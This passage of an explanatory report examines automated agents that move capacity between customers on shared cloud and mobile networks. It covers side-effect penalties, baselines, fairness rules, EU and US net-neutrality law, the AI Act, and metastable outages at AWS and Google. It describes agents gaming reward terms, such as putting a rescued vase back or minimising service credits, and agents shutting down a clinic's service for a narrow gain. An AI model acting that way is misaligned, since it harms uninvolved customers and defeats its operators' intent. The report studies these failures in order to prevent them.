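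How well a partition isolates a service depends on the workload running beside it. Yao and colleagues also recreated an older method of dividing a GPU. With this method, the radio software missed no deadlines when it ran beside the original study's light forecasting program, but it missed 99.98% of them beside the kind of calculation that language models perform. *PairSight* (2026) found similar variation for individual steps of AI models, where a single step's slowdown ranged from negligible to more than double depending on what ran next to it. A month without problems is therefore weak evidence that a partition works, particularly if a repair is about to change the neighbouring workload.

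Ordinary cloud software has the same weakness. In *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments*, Schiavo, Milanezi and colleagues (2026) put five customers with separate Kubernetes quotas on one machine and switched one customer's heavy load on and off in ten rounds. When that customer stressed every resource at once, a disk-heavy customer lost 67.6% of its disk throughput, and another customer's processor use fell by 56%. The disk-heavy customer lost more than a third of its throughput even when the neighbour stressed only the processor, the memory or the network. The experiment was designed to produce interference, so these results are closer to worst cases than to typical losses. Lower processor use is also only an indirect sign that users had to wait.

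There is less evidence on how common such contention is in public clouds. *Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction* (2025) describes a 24-hour probe of one rented virtual machine at each of three providers. The machines at AWS and Google showed persistent competition for the shared cache, while the one at Microsoft's Azure was mostly free of it. Three machines are far too few to rank the providers. The probe also counted only data displaced from the cache and did not measure whether responses slowed.

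### An agent that ignores everything but its target

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses side effects more generally, using the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The reward depends only on moving the box, so the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. An objective that covers only one part of the environment implicitly gives no value to the rest, and an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

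An agent rewarded for lowering customer A's p99 latency earns more by moving 29 units of capacity from customer B than by moving 20. The extra nine units cut A's p99 from 154 ms to 118 ms, but they add more than four seconds to B's, raising it to 4.6 seconds, and leave B with one unit of headroom. Rewarding the agent only for meeting the 250 ms objective would remove its reason to move more than 8.4 units, but the reward would still be the same whether those units came from B or from an ambulance service.

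The hidden channels add a different problem, because the agent's model may omit them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace negative side effects to incomplete models of the world. If an agent's model of the network includes processor cores but not memory bandwidth, the agent could harm B even while valuing B's service as highly as A's, and changing the reward wouldn't fix that.

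The usual proposal for the reward itself is an impact penalty. The agent's score becomes

task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. Suppose the agent minimises A's p99 plus β times the increase in B's. With β at 1, it moves 10 units and both customers meet the objective. With β at 0.1, it moves 20.4 units and B's p99 goes to 479 ms. A penalty with a badly chosen weight therefore gives B very little protection.

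The choice of d also matters. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose scoring each possible situation between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent could still bring it about. They define d as the average drop in these scores compared with the baseline, ignoring any increases. If the score falls by 1% for each step needed, and returning B's 10 units would take ten steps, the score for "B has all its capacity" drops from 1 to about 0.90. In the version that ignores the number of steps, the score stays at 1 because the agent can still return the units.

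This measure mainly penalises what the agent cannot undo, so it captures harm such as a broken vase better than harm such as slow service. A customer whose requests were delayed all afternoon has suffered even if the agent could have returned the capacity at any moment. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that such measures depend only on what the agent itself will be able to do later, and instead reward the agent for the future welfare of others. Both groups tested their ideas on agents in small grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues say that computing their measure exactly is impractical in anything much more complex. A network operator has an easier task in one respect, because it can define d directly as each customer's added latency and lost headroom.

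### Harm compared with what?

Judging whether a repair harmed B requires a baseline for B's service. The easiest baseline is the moment before the repair, because the operator already has the measurements. But comparing against it also captures changes the repair didn't cause. When B's load rises to 78 after the 10-unit move, its p99 is 230 ms higher than before the repair. Without the repair, it would have risen by 55 ms, from 154 to 209 ms, so the repair accounts for 175 ms of the increase.

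An agent penalised for every departure from the starting state also has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Under two of the three measures they tested, an agent with the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish can never return to its starting state. On a network, such an agent might hold back growth in B's traffic to keep B's latency from changing.

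Comparing with inaction, meaning what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, avoids that mistake but can create another. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to avoid the penalty, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An agent might similarly repair A, collect its reward and let A fail again. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed harm.

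The choice of baseline matters most when B was about to fail anyway. Suppose the agent moves 10 units from B to A, and ten minutes later a television programme raises B's load to 105 requests a second for 20 minutes. Even with its full 100 units, B would have fallen behind by 5 requests every second and built up a backlog of 6,000. With 90 units the backlog reaches 18,000. When the load returns to 70, B needs 15 minutes to clear it, compared with 3 minutes and 20 seconds if the agent had left B alone. (This assumes that nobody gives up waiting.)

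The agent appears to have caused the whole failure if B's service is compared with its state just before the repair. Comparing it with the promised 250 ms makes the repair appear to have made no difference, because B would have missed that objective either way. Only a comparison with inaction shows that the repair delayed 12,000 extra requests, while 6,000 would have been delayed without it.

Inaction is a poor baseline for measuring side effects if it leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car does no harm compared with inaction. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that customer B's database is about to crash. Compared with inaction, the agent could take all of B's capacity from the moment of the crash and harm nobody. But an engineer would restart the database within minutes,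 and B would need its capacity back to recover.

Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing "do nothing" with a course of action that people already know is safe, if not ideal. For a network, that could be whatever the staff and existing automation would normally have done, such as restarting the database. This seems the best baseline for deciding what a repair caused. Under it, the agent is responsible for delaying B's recovery but not for the crash. The promise is instead the baseline for deciding whether B has a claim against the operator. Using the promise to identify side effects would also miss harm that stays within the objective, such as B's rise from 154 to 230 ms.

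Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repair, so operators have to estimate it. Google's system compared each program with its copies on other machines, which works only for services with many copies. Sinha and colleagues replayed recorded traffic against fixed shares, but phones might have sent different traffic if the shares had been fixed. *CloudFormer* (2025) describes replaying a customer's requests on a machine with no neighbours. This method measures the harm from all sharing, including interference that existed before the repair. Cloud providers typically cannot see inside their customers' applications, so they may have to infer B's slowdown from signs such as processor and disk activity.

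### One total, or an account for each customer

An operator can add up harms and benefits over all customers or track them separately for each one. Suppose the operator counts every request slower than 250 ms as late. Before the repair, A has 7.4 late requests per second and B has almost none. After the 20-unit move, A has almost none and B has 5.7. The total falls by 22% because B has fewer users than A, but the repair has only moved the fault from A to B.

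A better repair was available here, since moving 10 units cuts the total to 1.1. But sometimes the lowest total requires ruining one customer's service. Suppose A's load has risen to 105 requests a second, above its capacity of 100. The only possible donor is C, a clinic's booking service with 25 units of capacity, a load of 5 and the same 250 ms objective. There isn't enough capacity to give both customers the headroom they need. The table compares three rules, with both refused and late requests counted as failed.

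| Rule | C's capacity afterwards | A's failed requests a second | C's failed requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 0 | 0.7 | 5 (all of them) |
| Best p99 for the worst-off customer, refusing nobody | 12.5 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| C stays within its objective, and A refuses what it can't serve in time | 23.4 | 22.6 | 0.05 |

The agent minimizes total failed requests, at 5.7 a second, by giving the clinic's service (C) no resources, which shuts it down. Any division of resources that stops C's queue from growing without limit results in at least 7 failed requests a second.

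The argument for judging by totals is that somebody has to lose here. If C is kept within its objective, about 17 more people every second fail to get a timely answer, through no fault of their own. A strict rule against harming anyone would also forbid nearly every reallocation, since even the 8.4-unit move, which repairs A completely, slows B from 154 to 213 ms.

However, A's faster pages don't help C, because the clinic's patients still can't book appointments. Counting requests also treats a missed appointment and a slow advertisement as equal. An operator can weight them differently, but it will rarely know what its customers' requests are worth. Small customers fare worst because shutting one down adds few failures to the total, so the system may take resources from the same small customer in every incident.

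Alamdari and colleagues describe the same choice in designing an agent's reward. If the agent is rewarded for the sum of everyone's expected welfare, a large gain for one person can outweigh a loss for another. They acknowledge that even a version that penalises only losses may let an agent do harm and offset it with enough good. Their alternative rewards the agent for the welfare of whoever is worst off. In the clinic example, the equivalent rule leaves both customers with a p99 latency of 614 ms, which is unacceptable for both, although neither loses everything.

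Sinha and colleagues reported that their controller reduced total unmet demand across the three slices by 33% in a short run and by 12.5% in a longer, busier one, compared with fixed shares. These figures don't show whether any slice did worse than it would have with its fixed share.

A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum service level for each customer that no repair may breach, and to use the total only to choose among repairs that meet every minimum. If the minimum is a p99 of 250 ms, the agent could move anything from 8.4 to 11.6 units from B to A, and the total would be best with a move of about 10. With A at 105 requests a second and C as the only donor, no division of capacity between A and C meets both minimums unless A turns requests away. The minimums don't determine which customer's service should suffer in that case, so someone at the operator has to decide in advance.

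## What other customers are owed

An operator that sets a minimum for each customer would naturally look to the contracts, but many contain no figure, and some customers have claims that their contracts don't mention. An agent that checks only contracts may treat capacity as free when somebody has a good claim to it.

### Guaranteed, burstable and best-effort service

Providers sell capacity on roughly three sets of terms. A customer with guaranteed service gets a fixed amount whenever it asks. A customer with burstable service has a smaller guaranteed amount, the baseline, and can use more when spare capacity is available. A best-effort customer gets whatever the provider can supply at the time.

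Kubernetes sorts pods into three classes. A pod is Guaranteed if its requests for processor time and memory equal its limits, BestEffort if it has no requests or limits, and Burstable if it falls in between. BestEffort pods are early candidates for eviction because any memory they use exceeds their request.

Customers of a burstable service can be owed more than its baseline. AWS's t3.micro virtual machine, for example, has a baseline of 10% of each of its two processors. It earns credits while it uses less than that and spends them when it needs more. If the machine has been mostly idle overnight, an agent that looked only at the baseline would take away burst capacity the customer had already earned.

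AWS also sells spare capacity as Spot Instances, at discounts of up to 90%, and can take them back with two minutes' notice. Spot customers have agreed to this in return for the lower price. Engineers call ordinary mobile service best effort too, but most of its customers have not agreed to lose service in return for a discount.

### What a breach costs the provider

In the version AWS published in 2022, its agreement for virtual machines promises 99.99% availability a month to customers who run machines in at least two separate zones of a region. AWS counts time as unavailable only when all those machines lose their external connections at once. If it misses the target, the customer can claim a credit against its bill:

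| Availability in the month | Time unreachable in 30 days | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% or more | Up to 4.3 minutes | None |
| 99% to 99.99% | 4.3 minutes to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95% to 99% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 30% |
| Below 95% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

The credit is normally the customer's only remedy. The agreement covers whether machines can be reached, but not how fast they respond. If a repair pushed service B's p99 latency to 4.6 seconds for a whole month, AWS would owe B's owner nothing under this agreement. Some agreements do cover speed; in the one for its Cosmos DB database, for example, Microsoft promises that 99% of small reads and writes will finish within 10 ms.

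A credit is a percentage of the customer's bill, so it measures the provider's loss rather than the customer's. That makes credits a poor thing for an agent to minimise, though an engineer might choose them because they are already in money and the provider actually pays them. Suppose A's owner pays $50,000 a month and each of 99 clinics pays $500. A 10% credit costs the provider $5,000 for A and $4,950 for all the clinics together, so the agent would breach the clinics' agreements to save $50. If each clinic lost $2,000 in missed appointments, the clinics would lose $198,000 in total. A's loss might be even larger, but the agent could not determine this.

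The steps in the table create another bad incentive. Once a customer has been unreachable for five minutes, the provider owes no extra credit for the next seven hours. An agent minimising credits would keep taking capacity from the customer it had already cut off.

Economists sometimes defend breaking a promise when the party that breaks it can fully compensate the other and still come out ahead. Service credits don't meet that condition, because they cannot exceed the customer's bill and the customer's losses can. Credits are a reasonable limit on liability, since a provider that insured every customer against every loss would have to charge far more, but that doesn't justify using them to measure harm.

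### The best-effort argument

Best-effort customers usually have no credits to claim, which suggests a simple rule for the agent. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Operators promise best-effort customers nothing.
2. Taking what nobody promised to a customer does not wrong that customer.
3. So the agent may take capacity from best-effort customers whenever a repair needs it.

Operators promise these customers internet access, though at no particular speed, so a customer who paid for a month and received none would have a good complaint. European law adds rights that don't depend on the operator's wording. ComReg's *Implementation of EU Open Internet Access Regulations in Ireland* (2023) quotes the main one, which lets users access and distribute information and use the applications and equipment they choose. A connection too slow for a video call makes part of that right useless. The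 promise is much closer to nothing for Spot customers, or for a company's own BestEffort pods.

If operators promise best-effort customers only a working connection, would taking the rest of their capacity wrong anybody? Suppose a clinic near a stadium holds video consultations over an ordinary mobile connection. The local cell can carry 50 megabits a second from phones to the network, shared equally among 20 active users, so each gets 2.5 megabits a second and the clinic's video needs 2. An agent then gives 30 megabits a second to a broadcaster's cameras, which leaves each ordinary user with 1, and the consultations freeze.

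The operator can fairly reply that the broadcaster paid for its capacity and the clinic could have done the same. If the operator had to treat every important user of a cheap connection as if they had bought an expensive one, few would buy the expensive one, and the operator would have less money to build capacity for anybody. The operator also probably doesn't know that the user is a clinic.

But the clinic is objecting to the loss of capacity it was already using, not asking for priority, and the operator could have foreseen that somebody's calls would fail. A café that promises nobody a table still treats a diner badly if it clears their table mid-meal for a bigger spender. The comparison fits a radio network less well, because no ordinary user holds a fixed piece of spectrum. Still, the operator seems to owe the clinic some care, such as leaving enough capacity for a basic video call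 or taking the capacity from elsewhere.

Operators don't always rely on the contract. In 2018 Verizon slowed the data connection of a California fire department's command vehicle while its crews were helping to fight the Mendocino Complex fire. The department had used up its monthly data allowance, and its plan permitted the slowdown. Verizon still called the slowdown a mistake, because its practice was to lift such limits for emergency responders.

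A customer can come to depend on capacity it has received for years but was never promised, so an operator can break the customer's application without breaching the contract. Suppose B's contract guarantees 80 units of capacity and contains no latency target, but the operator has provided 100 for five years. B's load is 70, and its owner has set its application to abandon any request that takes longer than 300 ms, which causes about one request in 8,000 to fail. If an agent moves the 20 unpromised units to A, B's p99 latency rises to 461 ms and one request in 20 fails.

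If customers gained a permanent right to better service than they were promised by receiving it for a long time, operators would have a reason to stop providing it. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a similar problem with Chubby, an internal service on which many of the company's other systems depend. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built software as though it never would. Its engineers began taking it down on purpose in any quarter when it had exceeded its availability target, so that nobody would depend on more than the target. This works within one company, but a commercial operator could hardly do it to paying customers.

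A better answer is that the operator owes B's owner notice. The owner has no permanent claim to the extra 20 units, but it can fairly expect a warning and time to change its software before the operator withdraws them permanently. The operator may be justified in skipping the warning if it borrows the units for a few minutes in an emergency, but not if it moves them permanently at three in the morning.

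Even if taking unpromised capacity wrongs nobody, it also doesn't follow that the agent may take it without approval. An operator might be entitled to that capacity and still want a person to decide, because the agent cannot tell which of its best-effort users are clinics.

### Three rules for scarce capacity

Claims alone don't settle how to share capacity when there is too little for everyone. Suppose a cell has 100 units of capacity. An ambulance service wants 50, broadband users want 70 and a meter-reading company wants 10, for a total of 130. Their current quotas are 30, 50 and 20.

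| | Wants | Present quota | Strict priority | Max-min fairness | Nobody worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 50 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Broadband | 70 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Meters | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Strict priority serves customers in a fixed order, meeting each one's demand in full before the next gets anything. The ambulance service gets all it wants and the meters, which come last, get nothing. This is right if the order reflects urgency and the urgent load is small. But if ambulance crews started streaming video and wanted 100 units, broadband customers would get nothing either, even those trying to reach a doctor. A cap on the top customer, like the maximum share in the radio policy described earlier, prevents this.

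Max-min fairness raises everyone's share equally until a customer has all it wants, then divides what is left among the others in the same way. In this example, the meters get the 10 they want, and the other two customers get 45 each. Nobody can gain without taking from someone who has the same or less. The rule protects small customers well, but it does not account for need, and it gives the ambulance service less than it wants so that broadband can have an equal share. The result also depends on who counts as one customer, because a company that opened ten accounts could collect ten shares.

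A rule that no customer may become worse off uses the present quotas as its baseline. The meters are using only 10 of their 20 units, so the agent can lend the other 10 to the ambulance service. It could equally lend them to broadband, because the rule does not specify who should gain. If lost headroom counts as a loss, as it should when the meters might need it, the agent cannot move any units. The rule also protects the existing division, however poor, and what it permits depends on the choice of baseline.

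Combining the rules works better. Suppose each slice first gets a guaranteed minimum of 30 units for the ambulance service, 40 for broadband and 5 for the meters. The ambulance service then has priority for the 20 more it wants, with its total capped at 60, and the last 5 units go to the slice with the least. The ambulance service ends with 50, broadband with 40 and the meters with 10. Broadband loses 10 units from its present quota, but nobody's service stops and the most urgent need is met in full.

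### What EU law protects

European law already limits one version of this choice. The European Union's Open Internet Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015), governs how operators treat internet traffic. Article 3(5) lets them offer specialised services, which they optimise for a particular use, such as a video link between ambulances and hospitals. As the European Commission's *Open internet* explains, the network must have enough capacity for these services as well as internet access. The services must not harm the availability or general quality of internet access, or substitute for it. The operator must also show that the use needs the optimisation.

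The Regulation protects the overall standard, or "general quality," of internet access, and does not guarantee the clinic or any other single user a particular speed. It covers only internet access, so if A and B are renting processors, the dispute between them is mostly about their contracts.

*Further Guidance on 5G Network Slicing* (2026), a draft from BEREC, the body that brings together Europe's national telecoms regulators, applies these rules to shared capacity. BEREC accepts that slices can borrow each other's unused bandwidth, largely automatically and by preset rules, and that this makes it easier to show there is enough capacity for both kinds of service. Operators assess their own services and don't need prior approval.

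In a mobile network, a specialised service may reduce the quality of internet access if the effect is unavoidable, minimal and short. BEREC would also consider the affected area, since a slice in a few cells has little effect on the network as a whole. But operators must not persistently degrade access for the people in those cells, and they must add capacity to deal with recurring congestion. Useful evidence includes the number of congested cells, traffic in the busiest hour and customers' complaints.

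The draft supports two different answers for the clinic beside the stadium. It treats harm limited to a specific event, such as a concert, as potentially acceptable, but it also singles out stadium cameras as a case needing particular attention and asks for more capacity if saturation is persistent. One concert is probably acceptable, but forty matches a year start to look like a recurring problem, even if each lasts only three hours. An agent that judged every match separately would miss that pattern.

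In its *Consultation Response* (2026), the digital rights group epicenter.works considers the draft too lenient. It wants specialised services to return borrowed capacity whenever internet access needs it again. It also objects to treating the risk of harm as negligible if operators honour their contracts and nobody has observed degradation, because mobile contracts state only theoretical speeds. Both points seem sound. A return condition would suit an agent especially well, because the agent could check it continuously. Under the Regulation, capacity that internet users need is hard to describe as available "in addition" to their service.

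BEREC took comments on the draft until 6 August (BEREC, 2026) and scheduled the final text for its fourth plenary meeting of the year (BEREC, *Public debriefing*, 2026). Under the draft's own terms, BEREC's existing guidelines take precedence wherever the two conflict.

Other rules apply when an agent moves capacity between two internet subscriptions. Operators may sell a faster tier, but BEREC says it should not push other subscriptions below their contract terms. In Britain, which kept the Regulation after leaving the EU, the operator EE began selling priority access in August 2026. Pearce (2026) reports in *EE enters the Fast Lane with commercial network slicing launch* that EE's service puts eligible users first during congested periods. That is when priority for one user leaves less capacity for the others.

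If the operator sorts internet traffic into categories, it must do so by technical need and not for commercial reasons. An agent that chose which traffic to slow by comparing service credits would probably break this rule. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, congestion management is an exception to equal treatment, but only in exceptional and temporary situations, so the exception does not cover a repair that an agent makes every evening.

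### The Digital Networks Act

These rules may soon move into a new law. On 21 January 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would consolidate much of EU telecoms law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). BEREC (2026) found that the proposal keeps most of the Open Internet Regulation's provisions. Article 93(6) would give the Commission a new power to set detailed conditions for specialised services.

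The proposal leaves out the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts and regulators use to interpret it. This could matter for automated repairs, because the tolerance for unavoidable, minimal and short harm on mobile networks comes from recital 17. Without it, an operator would have less support in the text for briefly borrowing resources from internet users, unless the Commission restored the tolerance under its new power.

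Parliament could also change the rules. epicenter.works' *Digital Networks Act* (2026) warned in July that amendments in a leaked committee draft would open loopholes for paid fast lanes. On 1 December, EU ministers only took note of a progress report on the proposal, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*, so the 2015 Regulation still applies. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner listed spectrum, satellite services, the retirement of copper networks and governance, but not net neutrality, as the subjects needing more negotiation.

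### The United States and priority for emergencies

American operators have far more freedom. On 2 January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, a federal appeals court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 net neutrality rules. The court held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so it is not subject to the rules for common carriers, which must serve all customers on equal terms. The ruling left no federal equivalent of Article 3(5) to protect general internet access from a paid slice.

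State laws survived the ruling. California's 2018 law bans paid priority for particular internet traffic and forbids operators from using other services to evade the ban, but it leaves room for emergency communications. Another federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. Contracts and consumer protection law also still apply, so an operator that advertises one quality of service and deliberately delivers another can face legal action.

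Operators can use this freedom for a good cause. In 2024, for example, T-Mobile launched T-Priority, a slice of its 5G network for police, fire and ambulance services. The company has advertised it as giving responders up to five times the network resources of an average customer.

The case for such priority is strong because it is based on need. A paramedic sending a heart trace should not have to compete with holiday videos for capacity. But the more responders are present, the less capacity is left for everyone else. Suppose "five times" meant that each responder's traffic had a weight of five, in a cell with 100 ordinary users. Compared with equal shares for everyone, two responders would reduce each ordinary user's share by about 7%. Twenty responders at a major fire would reduce it by 40%, at a time when residents are looking up evacuation routes and calling their families.

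Priority of this kind also depends on the subscriber rather than the task, so a firefighter's software update may go ahead of a resident's call for help over the internet. An agent that extends emergency priority should therefore have a cap, a minimum for ordinary users and an end time. BEREC considers its similar ambulance example likely to be permissible under the EU rules, provided there is enough capacity for everyone else.

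### When the EU AI Act applies

The open internet rules apply whether a person or an agent moves the capacity. The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on the software. Annex III of the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if the provider intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 defines that infrastructure using a list in another EU law. The list includes cloud services, data centres and public telecoms networks, and most of the controllers discussed here work on such infrastructure.

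It is much less clear whether they are safety components. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(14) covers a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 more narrowly describes systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

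An agent that moves capacity to lower A's latency manages performance, so on this reading it is probably not high-risk. An agent whose provider sells it to keep emergency calls working during overload is much more likely to count as a safety component. A general repair agent that happens to control the ambulance slice is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger patients, which fits the wording of Article 3(14), but its intended purpose may be ordinary performance. Under the Act, intended purpose depends largely on the provider's own instructions and marketing, so the provider has some influence over how its agent is classified.

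Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, among other duties. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. But Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment, which is the one that would most naturally cover the effects on other customers.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Providers can already prepare for some of these duties. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has published the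 reference to a first harmonised standard, on quality management, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17.

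## How one repair sets off further failures

In the earlier examples, donors only had to run with less capacity. On a live network, other people and programs also react to the change. Users' software resends unanswered requests, health checks take slow servers out of service, and other controllers try to obtain more capacity. Each reaction usually makes sense on its own, but together they can turn a reasonable repair into an outage that spreads to uninvolved customers and continues after the agent has undone the repair.

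### Retries that keep a service overloaded

Most software that calls a network service resends a request if no answer arrives within a set time. This helps when a message has been lost, but it makes an overload worse because it sends extra requests to a service that already has more than it can handle.

Moving 10 units from service B to service A looked like the best repair earlier. It left B with 90 units for a load of 70 requests a second, and both services met their objectives. Suppose that the software on users' devices waits one second for B to answer, resends the request once, waits another second and gives up. B handles requests in order of arrival and has no way to identify the abandoned ones. Then a ten-second burst raises B's load to 105 requests a second.

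With its original 100 units, B would fall behind by 5 requests a second. The queue would reach 50 requests, nobody would wait more than half a second, and B would clear the queue within two seconds of the burst ending. With 90 units, B falls behind by 15 requests a second. After six seconds a new request has to wait a full second, and a second later the first retries arrive.

| Time since the burst began | Queue with 100 units | Wait | Queue with 90 units | Wait |
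|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 30 | 0.3 s | 90 | 1 s |
| 10 seconds (burst ends) | 50 | 0.5 s | 465 | 5.2 s |
| 12 seconds | 0 | 0 s | 600 | 6.7 s |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 0 s | 3,000 | 33 s |

After the burst, users again make 70 requests a second, which 90 units could handle. But users' software now sends each request twice, so B receives 140 a second and the queue keeps growing. B's servers work at full speed, but every answer arrives after the user's software has timed out. Returning the 10 units to B doesn't help, because 100 units still can't handle 140 requests a second.

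Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop inside the system keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The paper describes such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

Whether B can recover unaided depends on its load and on how persistent its users' software is. If the software sends each request up to 1 + r times, B recovers from any temporary overload only if

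L × (1 + r) < C

where L is the load and C the capacity, as before. With one retry and 100 units, B is safe below 50 requests a second. At 70 it is vulnerable, meaning that it copes with its normal load but a large enough trigger will bring it down. It was already vulnerable before the repair. What the repair changed was the size of the trigger, since the longest burst of this strength that B could survive fell from about 20 seconds to about 6. A p99 graph would not have shown this.

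Operators run services in the vulnerable range because staying out of it is expensive. In this case, they would have to leave half of B's capacity idle. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) handling 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

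Huang and colleagues also distinguish triggers that raise a system's load from those that lower its capacity. Taking capacity from a donor is the second kind. In an example from their slides, interference cuts a service's capacity from 1,000 requests a second to 600 while its load is 700. Retries double the load to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

Operators usually recover by reducing the incoming work. B's operator could turn away enough users to keep incoming requests below 45 a second, or could discard the queue. Discarding the 3,000 queued requests would do little harm, because most of the people who sent them have stopped waiting.

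Preventing these failures requires changing how clients retry or how servers handle retries. Clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, which is called exponential back-off. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, prefer a server that answers first attempts before retries, because this avoids the added waiting. With that rule, B would answer all 70 new requests a second even with thousands of retries in the queue. An agent that only moves capacity can make neither change, but if engineers have worked out where the limit lies, it could check whether a proposed move would make a donor vulnerable. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose finding such limits by combining queueing models, simulators and emulated services.

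Metastable failures make up a good share of the worst outages. Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and the most common duration was four to ten hours. The sample excludes failures too small for a public report, and some reports were so brief that the researchers had to judge whether a loop was present.

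### AWS, April 2011: copies that used up the free storage

AWS stores copies of each customer's virtual disks, called volumes, on several servers. In 2011, when a server lost contact with the server holding the other copy of a volume, the storage software treated that copy as lost and looked for free space to make a new copy. This normally took milliseconds. Until it succeeded, the customer's programs could not read or write the data.

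AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) traces the outage to a routine capacity upgrade. During the upgrade, traffic went onto a backup network too small to carry it, so many storage servers lost contact with all the others. Engineers reversed the change, which caused a large number of servers to look for space to copy their volumes at the same time. They used up all the free storage in their cluster and kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the affected availability zone, a group of data centres that AWS keeps separate from its others, stopped responding. The flood of requests also exposed a bug that crashed some servers, which left more volumes to copy.

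The failure also affected customers in other zones, because one set of control software handled the whole region's requests to create volumes. Requests for the failing zone waited so long that they occupied all of this software's threads, and requests for healthy zones began to fail. Programs already running in those zones were largely unaffected, but for about 11 hours, customers who tried to start replacement machines there got far more errors than usual. Recovery took days, partly because staff had to move physical servers from elsewhere in the region. AWS could not restore 0.07% of the failing zone's volumes to a consistent state.

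AWS then enlarged its reserve of free storage. It also changed the software to try reconnecting to the old copies first and to search for free space less often, and it planned shorter timeouts and more separation between the zones' control software. An agent that had lent out some of the free storage beforehand would have made the shortage worse.

### Google Cloud, June 2019: maintenance in several places at once

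On 2 June 2019 Google's maintenance automation stopped programs that control the company's network. Google attributed this to a bug combined with two normally harmless settings. Engineers had configured the programs to stop during maintenance and had marked them as eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug allowed the automation to stop them in several locations at once. Stopping them in one location would probably have done little harm, because the programs elsewhere would have kept running.

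The network kept using its last known routes for a few minutes and then withdrew some of them. This left much less capacity between the affected sites, too little to carry the traffic. Google Cloud customers in several US regions lost data packets for up to about four and a half hours. Traffic to Google's storage service fell by about 30%, and roughly 1% of Gmail users had trouble with their accounts. The network prioritized small, urgent messages over bulk transfers, so customers who moved large amounts of data suffered more of the loss. The congestion also slowed the tools engineers were using to find the fault.

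The outage lasted because engineers had to rebuild the network's configuration and redistribute it once the control programs were back. This explains the outage without a retry loop. Google switched off the maintenance automation until it had safeguards against stopping programs in several places at once. It also changed the software that receives stop commands to refuse any that would do this, whoever sent them, and extended how long the network could run on its last known routes.

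### AWS, December 2021: added capacity and a flood of connections

AWS runs monitoring, login checks and other basic functions on an internal network. A set of devices connects this network to the main one, where customers' programs run. AWS (2021) reported that the outage on 7 December began when an automated action added capacity to a service on the main network. This caused a large number of programs on the internal network to open connections at once. The connecting devices became overloaded, messages slowed down, and the programs tried to connect more often. The programs had well-tested code to make them back off in such conditions, but a hidden fault stopped it from working properly.

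The congestion also cut off the engineers' live monitoring data, so they had to work from logs. The devices took nearly seven hours to recover fully. Customers' running servers were unaffected, but customers could not reliably start new ones, and programs that crashed during those hours could not restart on AWS's container services. Calls and chats failed at businesses that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect. To relieve the devices, engineers switched off EventBridge for two hours. This service passes messages between customers' programs, and its deliveries ran late for about another four hours.

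AWS disabled the scaling activity, began correcting the back-off fault and added network settings to protect the devices. Adding capacity had caused trouble before. *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (AWS, 2020) identifies the trigger as "a relatively small addition of capacity" to a data-streaming service. Each front-end server kept a thread open for every other one, so the new servers pushed all of them past the operating system's thread limit.

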